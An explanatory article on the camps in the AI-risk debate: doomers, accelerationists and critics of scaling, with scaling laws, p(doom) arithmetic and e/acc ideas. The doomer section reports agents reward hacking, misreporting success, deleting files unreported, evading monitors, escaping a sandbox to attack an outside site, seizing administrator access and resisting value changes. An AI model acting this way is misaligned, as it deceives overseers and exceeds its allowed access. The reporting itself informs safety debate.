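# Doomers, accelerationists and critics of scaling: the camps in the debate over AI risk

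## What the argument is about: scaling, general intelligence and extinction

The public debate over AI risk is about how dangerous artificial intelligence is, how fast companies should develop it and how far governments should restrain them. It reached a wide audience after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Journalists usually sort the participants into two camps, doomers and accelerationists. Doomers (often a hostile label) think advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Accelerationists, whom some writers call boosters or boomers, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Critics of scaling fit neither camp. They oppose the pursuit of ever larger models because of the social and environmental harm it causes, and they do not rely on arguments about extinction.

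### Scaling

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power (compute, for short), more data and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the classic measurement of the effects of scaling. The team, at OpenAI, trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They scored each model by its test loss, which is measured on text the model had not seen in training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a model that predicts text better has a lower loss.

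Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. When the researchers divided a compute budget well between model size and data, the curve was close to

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is the important part, because it is so small. If C grows tenfold, L shrinks to 10^−0.05 of its former value, which is about 0.89. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

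| Increase in compute | Cut in loss |
|---|---|
| 2 times | about 3% |
| 10 times | about 11% |
| 100 times | about 21% |
| 10,000 times | about 37% |
| 1,000,000 times | about 50% |

Steady gains therefore require multiplying the resources repeatedly. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first but yields a slightly smaller improvement. Kaplan and colleagues described this as "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

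The 11 percent figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one family of models in 2020. *Scaling Laws* also noted that the curve must eventually flatten, because even a perfect reader of English cannot always guess the next word. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds a fixed floor to the formula and applies the power law only to the loss above it. The slope also differs between experiments, so the text treats the law as a local description of the data.

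More important for the public debate, people care about what an AI system can do, and its abilities need not improve at the same slow rate as its test loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". An 11 percent cut in loss might bring nothing that a user would notice, or it might bring the ability to write working software, and the formula can't predict which. People still disagree about how much capability each further step in scale adds.

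The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that compute for training the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because chips deliver more for each dollar. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expected the year's investment in AI to exceed the whole output of a top-30 national economy.

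Training larger models is no longer the only way to use more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from letting a model work longer on each answer. Working longer uses more compute on every request.

All three camps reason from this pattern. Doomers think scaling will keep making AI more capable for as long as somebody pays for it, whether or not anyone can control the result. Accelerationists believe that money can buy progress, so limiting the spending would sacrifice progress. Critics of scaling focus on the inputs, because multiplying compute also requires far more electricity, chips and data, and more human labour to prepare the data.

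### General intelligence, superintelligence and control

Much of the debate is about where scaling might lead. Companies most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

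Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts psychological tests in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both were strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also propose ten abilities, but would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system might beat the median adult on all ten and still fall well short of the top one percent. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may simply be using different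 thresholds.

A further step is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda by Casper and colleagues, describes it as AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level". Most arguments about extinction concern systems of this kind, which people might be unable to outwit or switch off.

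Whether such a system would be dangerous depends partly on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions. This is difficult. For example, if engineers reward a coding system whenever its program passes a set of tests, the system may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward.

The word "alignment" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one conception, a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. On another, which concerns AGI, it is aligned if its separate skills work together towards a given goal. A company may therefore be right to report better alignment because its chatbot follows instructions more closely, and a doomer may also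 be right to doubt that anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which can conflict.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future, which includes futures where people survive but no longer decide anything important. Loss of control is a related but weaker term, which the *International AI Safety Report* applies to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report, published in February 2026, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this. By July, Casper and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning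 of loss of control. One example is a system recognising a test and acting differently during it.

### Two research communities

Researchers studied the dangers of AI well before ChatGPT, in two communities that developed largely separately. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both became established from the mid-2010s onwards, as organisations began deploying AI systems.

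AI safety is the community concerned mainly with controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe. Its ideas grew out of the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes a 1998 call by Yudkowsky for superhuman AI as fast as possible, because he believed it would solve humanity's problems. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

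These worries became an engineering programme in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision of work too large for people to check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Funding came at about the same time from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, made risks from advanced AI an official focus in 2016. According to Justen, whose employer Open Philanthropy funds, it has since given more than $530 million.

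AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and harm from AI already in use. It grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society. According to Bo and colleagues, it gained momentum when working systems began to do visible, documented harm. An early case was sentencing tools used by courts that turned out to be racially biased. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates a group on fairness in machine learning to December 2014 and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to November 2017. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, became annual events in 2018, according to *AI Safety* (2024).

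When an AI system fails, a safety researcher tends to suspect that somebody gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose the objective, whose history is in the data and who suffers from the mistakes. If the system is a sentencing tool, the safety researcher would tend to look for a better technical specification, while the ethics researcher may conclude that courts should not use the tool at all.

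Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed inside one community, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two. However, 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Sorting papers by keyword is a rough method, and the sample leaves out work that never reached a conference.

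Neither AI safety nor AI ethics is the same as a camp. AI safety includes both Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, and researchers who build leading models at Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they distrusted OpenAI on safety. Critics of scaling have strong ties to AI ethics, though plenty of fairness research takes no position on model size. Accelerationists have no comparable research field. Their name comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022.

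### How the debate came to have two sides

ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, an internet record at the time, according to the New Statesman, and the older arguments suddenly had an audience. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI.

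Coverage that year at first described more than two sides. In March Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) sorted criticism of AI into five areas: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. In September *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a *New York Times* essay co-written by the security expert Bruce Schneier, distinguished fears about the far future from alarm over the chatbots and deepfakes already in use.

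OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss him without notice. Helfrich reports in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* that the board said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in solidarity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had heard of the decision minutes before Altman did, and offered to hire him and his colleagues. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in a weekend, and more than 700 of its 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sided with the board, but he then signed the letter too and said he deeply regretted his part. Altman was back with a new board by Wednesday 22 November, Dazed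 reported.

Reporters quickly offered explanations for the firing of OpenAI's CEO. On 18 November, Fortune (2023) linked it to a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers", and Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) described a cultural rift. Two days later, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Goudarzi's (2023) account, *A tale of two camps*.

The evidence for this reading was thin. Fortune called it one leading early theory, Axios conceded that the full story was unknown, and the board's own statement concerned candour. Altman also fit the accelerationist label poorly, having signed the statement on extinction six months earlier. Commercial interests were involved too. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* observed that the doomers tended to be well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while the boomers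 were more often smaller firms trying to catch up. Even so, the two-camp account, with its clear plot and famous protagonist, persisted.

Some writers objected to the division into two camps within months. Helfrich, who works on AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, called it "overly simplistic" and a possible distraction. In January 2024 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman retold the OpenAI story in the magazine Prospect, then discussed problems it left out: biased systems that help decide criminal cases and welfare claims, and training data that favour rich, English-speaking countries. One of Semafor's writers had already complained in March 2023 that the working conditions of people who label data, and the use of artists' work without consent, were getting little attention. People have since also complained about the electricity and water that AI consumes. Many of the people who make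 these complaints also reject the pursuit of ever larger models as such, and the story of doomers against accelerationists omitted these critics of scaling.

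## Doomers: the label and the argument for catastrophe

The word "doomer" is older than the public argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected society to collapse once oil ran short. People later applied it to pessimists about overpopulation, pollution and nuclear weapons, and in the 2010s to an online subculture with its own slow, gloomy music. In these older uses, a doomer usually expects disaster and sees little point in trying to prevent it.

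The word mostly lost its fatalism when journalists and opponents began applying it to people worried about AI. In 2025 Martin Kaste, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, used "AI doomers" for people who want to "hit the brakes". One of them, the economist James Miller, had put off a risky brain operation because he expects superhuman AI to end civilisation within a few years or, if he is very lucky, to offer him a safer treatment. Jonathan Liu, the most fatalistic person in the report, was not a campaigner. He had built an AI agent that swipes through a dating app for its user. He put the chance of doom at about 50 percent and smiled about it "because there's nothing we can do about it".

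Some people accept the label, including Liron Shapira, who calls his interview show *Doom Debates*. Most researchers prefer to say they work on AI safety or existential risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, dislikes even the term "AI safety". He told Kaste that "safety is for seat belts", and that people in a car heading for a cliff should talk about stopping. Some in his circle use the half-joking name "AI notkilleveryoneism".

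### Three positions under one label

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, hold the most extreme of the positions people call doomer. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would literally kill everyone, whoever built it. The prediction is conditional, and they wrote the book as a plea to stop. Soares had spent about ten years trying to solve alignment before he concluded that the work was going too badly to finish in time.

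Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think the danger is serious but avoidable. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it, and in 2024 he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Bengio put it at 20 percent in 2023 and has since started a nonprofit to design safer systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns about the technology his company builds. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

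People in all three positions take the same basic argument seriously. It has four premises:

1. People will build AI far beyond human ability.
2. Present training cannot reliably set its aims.
3. Such an AI would have both reason and means to resist correction.
4. Humanity may not get a second try.

The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that a conflict over resources is enough. If a powerful system's goal requires ever more energy, and people need energy too, the system's choices determine who gets it. Yudkowsky, Hinton and Amodei disagree mainly about how likely each premise is.

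### Will people build AI far beyond human ability?

The case for the first premise rests on the trend in scaling and the investment behind it. Growiec and Prettner collected forecasts of when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people, with dates from 2027 to 2047. Once AI can do AI research, it could help build its successor, which could build a better one. Many doomers expect this feedback loop to take AI quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

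The usual objection is that present methods will not produce superhuman AI. Kaste reports that some critics doubt these methods can reach even human-level intelligence. Power supplies, cooling and the limits of chip-making could also slow progress. Doomers reply that enough investment can overcome some of these shortages. They also say that their premise doesn't depend on a particular method or date, so it could still hold if scaling stalls and somebody finds another route.

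That reply is sound, but the further off the danger is, the weaker the other premises become. If an AI arrives in 2060 by an unknown method, researchers will have decades to work on alignment, and nobody can say today how hard that AI would be to align.

People could also decide not to build it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Miller thinks the incentives make this unlikely. Each company can reason that a rival would build the same thing a week later, so holding back would gain humanity almost nothing. Governments can reason the same way about China. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that restraint in one country fails if the others carry on.

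### Can present training set an AI's aims?

Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding it for scoring well on some measure, rather than by writing the aims in directly. A model can score well without doing good work, as with the coding system that tampers with its tests. Growiec and Prettner connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target.

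Training can go wrong even when the target is right, because a model may learn a different aim that earns the same score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes models trained to spot pneumonia on chest scans. The models partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

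Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself solve the problem. A superintelligence might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

The best current evidence on this premise concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In an early example, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that a human judge thought it had grabbed the ball. Today's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, have more ways to do this. In a 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces, the testing group METR found cheating in 80 percent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions did not change the rate, and asking for only the methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent.

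Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

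| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

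The strongest objection the doomers' opponents can make to this premise is that training can evidently make a great difference to how often models cheat. In the table, the worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend in cheating, up or down, as models become more able, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a good deal. Rogero's review also calls the evidence on ability and cheating mixed. On this view, alignment is an engineering problem that some companies are getting better at solving.

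Doomers reply that a rate of 0.8 percent still means about eight cheats in every thousand runs, and that companies run agents far more often than that. A low score may also understate how often a model cheats if the model recognises the test, as Anthropic warns in notes on its own audits. Doomers also argue that some fixes hide the problem. Rogero describes developers who trained a model against the verdicts of a monitor that read its written reasoning, which could teach the model to disguise its reasoning while it kept cheating.

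AISI's findings support some of this worry. It gave models hacking exercises with fixed rules and counted any step outside those rules as cheating. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. One model faced an exercise that was impossible because of a configuration error. It ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

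Agents also cheat outside tests, though serious cheating is rarer there. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents severely misrepresented their success and some severely evaded monitoring. Each happened in about 2 percent of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

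All this is good evidence that developers still cannot reliably make models do what they intend, but much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and an agent that takes a shortcut on a coding task may have no aims once the task ends. Anthropic experiments cited by Rogero come closer to showing lasting aims, because models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand.

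### Would it resist correction, and could it?

Doomers argue that an AI with the wrong goal could be catastrophic because people might not always be able to switch it off. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources. An AI told to maximise a company's profits cannot do so once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Growiec and Prettner note that Anthropic's Claude has already resisted a change to its values in an experiment.

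People may willingly give AI the means to cause a catastrophe, because companies that let it make decisions will tend to outcompete those that wait for human approval. Software, unlike a human expert, can also copy itself onto any suitable hardware.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of the extinction argument, objects that machines lack the desire to survive that evolution gave animals, and that engineers need not build it in. Doomers answer that their argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because having any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself. This reply holds only for open-ended goals, since a program that translates a letter and then stops has little reason to keep running. Its force therefore depends largely on whether companies build systems that pursue broad goals for long periods, which the commercial value of agents encourages them to do.

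Another objection is that other AI systems could watch a dangerous one and raise the alarm. However, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports that in experiments with more than 20,000 agents, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents were copying a trick, which is very different from conspiring against people, but the results suggest that similar AI systems would be poor at guarding against one another.

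An incident in July 2026 illustrated several of these worries. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. Nobody had given them the goal of breaking into other companies' computers. They did it as a step towards a better score, which is roughly the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. But they were after a test result, and people found out and stopped them.

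### Is there no second try?

The last premise is that engineers cannot make AI safe by learning from accidents, as they normally do with new technology, because an AI that has taken control will not let anyone switch it off and try again. Growiec and Prettner add that getting the aims right at the start may not be enough, because circumstances change and people revise their values as they learn. An AI with good but fixed aims might refuse to change course when its actions had a harmful side effect. They therefore also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction.

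The natural objection is that AI will probably improve in stages, and that weaker systems will cause accidents people can learn from. The Hugging Face attack could be one such accident. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Even Soares hopes that progress will be gradual enough for people to notice and react.

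Doomers reply that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. A system that cannot escape has to accept correction, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could escape. Companies also might not act on the lessons. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models had been misusing an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed in early July, when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

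So far, people have had second tries and have not always used them well. The premise is about a later point, when a system is powerful enough that a failure would be permanent. Nobody knows whether people would recognise that point before reaching it.

### What p(doom) measures

People often summarize their view of the argument as a single number, p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term probably began in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. It was a dark in-joke for years before it appeared in newspapers in 2023.

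The estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner list LeCun at below 0.01 percent, Elon Musk at 10 to 20, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at 70 and Yudkowsky above 95. There are no past cases to check these figures against. Users' estimates on the prediction site Metaculus imply a risk of about 3 percent from AI by 2100, but forecasting contests don't help much either, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster who wrongly predicted survival.

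Estimates of p(doom) often measure different things, partly because people define doom differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery. Somebody who says "doom" might mean either. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for different outcomes, set out in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*: a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Lists of p(doom) usually give his figure as 50 percent, which makes him sound far surer of mass death than he is.

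The estimates also cover different periods. Some are for this decade, some are for this century, and many don't specify. Some are conditional on superintelligence arriving, while others include the chance that it never does. Hinton has given two estimates at once, one above 50 percent based on his own reading of the evidence, and one between 10 and 20 percent that allows for the views of other experts.

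Breaking the number into steps makes it more useful. Growiec and Prettner use four:

- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its aims are wrong when it does.
- p₄ is the chance that its aims start out right but it cannot correct them later.

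Doom requires the AI to arrive and to take over, and its aims to be wrong either at the start or later. So

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Suppose a person has no idea about any step and sets all four to 0.5. The bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Multiplying that by 0.5 twice gives 0.1875, or about 19 percent. The rest of this table uses the same calculation with other values.

| Value of every step | p(doom) |
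|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 5% |
| 0.4 | about 10% |
| 0.5 | about 19% |
| 0.6 | about 30% |
| 0.7 | about 45% |

Someone who raises their estimate for every step from 0.5 to 0.6 has changed their mind only slightly about each one, but their p(doom) rises by more than half. Two people whose estimates are 0.3 and 0.7 get results that differ ninefold. A large gap between two published figures can therefore come from several moderate disagreements in the same direction.

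People with the same total can also disagree about the separate steps. Growiec and Prettner get about 20 percent again if AI is certain to arrive (1) but probably does not take over (0.3), with 0.3 and 0.5 for the last two steps. If such AI arrived tomorrow, the person who had put 0.5 on every step would have to double their estimate to about 38 percent, while the other person's would not change. The economists chose these values themselves to match well-known totals, and they know of no survey that has asked experts about the separate steps.

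The estimate also depends on the number of steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95, which multiply to about 5 percent. Adding 0.1 to each of the first five raises the result to about 12 percent. Yudkowsky objects to this method in general. He argues that a long chain pushes the estimate down, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 1 and forget that the later steps become likelier if the early ones happen.

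Someone with a low p(doom) can still want strong precautions. Growiec and Prettner asked how much a planner acting for all humanity should pay to remove the risk of extinction, and found that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety. If the risk could not be brought to zero, the planner might prefer not to build the technology at all. That choice depends on how much extra wealth adds to wellbeing. If the benefit of each increase eventually shrinks to almost nothing, no amount of growth can make up for extinction. Enough growth can justify the risk if wellbeing can rise without limit, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

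### Is Amodei a doomer?

Amodei could fairly be called a doomer, if the word means someone who thinks that AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. His estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly is higher than Bengio's figure, although Amodei's wording could include outcomes short of extinction. Yet he also expects AI to cure diseases and make the world far richer, and he said in a 2025 interview that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. He mentioned his father, who died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later.

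The word "doomer" combines a belief about danger with a view about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the belief and want AI development to stop. Amodei shares much of the belief but runs Anthropic, one of the companies they want to stop. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes how, by 2026, the company was slowing some of its own work and asking for a slower pace worldwide. Calling Amodei a doomer exaggerates his pessimism, but "accelerationist" doesn't fit him either, given his warnings.

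Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have companies that care about safety at the front. This may be true, but Miller expects very similar reasoning from every company in the race, including the reckless ones, and the defence gets weaker if Anthropic's own progress makes its rivals hurry. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on whether anyone could stop the race, and Amodei and Soares disagree about that much more than about the danger.

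## Accelerationists: the label and the argument for speed

The word "accelerationism" comes from philosophy. In the 1970s the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether people could escape capitalism by pushing its disruptive forces further instead of resisting them. In the 1990s Nick Land, a British philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed a bleaker version of the idea, in which capitalism escapes human control and produces machines that eliminate humanity. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name in 2010 in a hostile account of these ideas. Since then left-wing writers have used it for plans to move beyond capitalism using the technology it created, and far-right extremists have used it for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society.

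Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, kept the name but is far more cheerful. The word "effective" comes from effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos invited people to join. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the computing start-up Extropic.

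Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, defended e/acc online as nonpartisan and optimistic, and described himself as a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, found this very funny, because he and other "original" accelerationists, who follow the older philosophy, had always seen e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism".

### From physics to free markets

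In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing energy.
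3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind. Capitalism is a form of intelligence that steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow.
4. People should therefore speed the process up, mainly by leaving markets and technology alone.

The case against regulation rests on a result from biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Applied to a market, it concerns firms that each grow at a fixed rate. If g is their average growth rate and V is the variance of the rates, both weighted by size, then

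dg/dt = V

Suppose half the market grows at 2 percent a year and half at 10 percent. The average is 6 percent, and each half is 4 points away from it, so the variance V is 0.04² = 0.0016. The average starts to rise by 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain market share. If every firm grew at 6 percent, the average would never change. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulators slow progress when they make everyone behave alike.

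The formula is correct, but "fitness" here means only speed of growth, so a firm that grows quickly by selling something harmful counts as fit. The thermodynamic argument has a similar gap, because its first three steps, even if true, describe what tends to happen, while the fourth is about what people ought to do. One reader illustrated this in a reply under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Thermodynamics also predicts the direction of a process but not its speed, and wood, for example, can sit in oxygen for centuries without burning.

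The argument doesn't require the winners to be human, and e/acc's founders accept this. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and predict that intelligence will have to leave it behind to reach the stars. Jezos and bayeslord aren't worried about "zombie" intelligence, which has no experiences, because they expect conscious systems to outcompete it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on LessWrong, identifies this expectation as a crux. The *Notes* offer no evidence that consciousness helps a system gather energy. If it doesn't, the process e/acc trusts could fill the universe with machines that have no experiences.

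### How the aims reached investors and officials

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth makes nearly everything else possible, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He wants markets to direct technology because no planner can know what buyers and sellers know. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its value and everyone else gets the rest.

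Andreessen and Jezos agree about speed but disagree about who the future is for. Andreessen names both Jezos and Land among his "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". Yet he insists that the machine serves people, and he would like the world to have 50 billion people.

Andreessen's list of enemies includes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He thus treats AI safety researchers, environmentalists and AI ethics researchers as one opponent, regardless of any disagreements among them. Andreessen denied that his philosophy was political or utopian, but Meyer replied in Fortune (2023) that it was both. Andreessen's firm still promotes the text, and in January 2026 reposted a 2023 conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen.

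By 2023 Andreessen and Tan had both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Another investor, Lonsdale, interviewed Verdon on his podcast and presented e/acc as an opposing force to doomers and to degrowth, the movement for reducing consumption. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, cited effective accelerationism by name, while other technology executives simply asked for less regulation.

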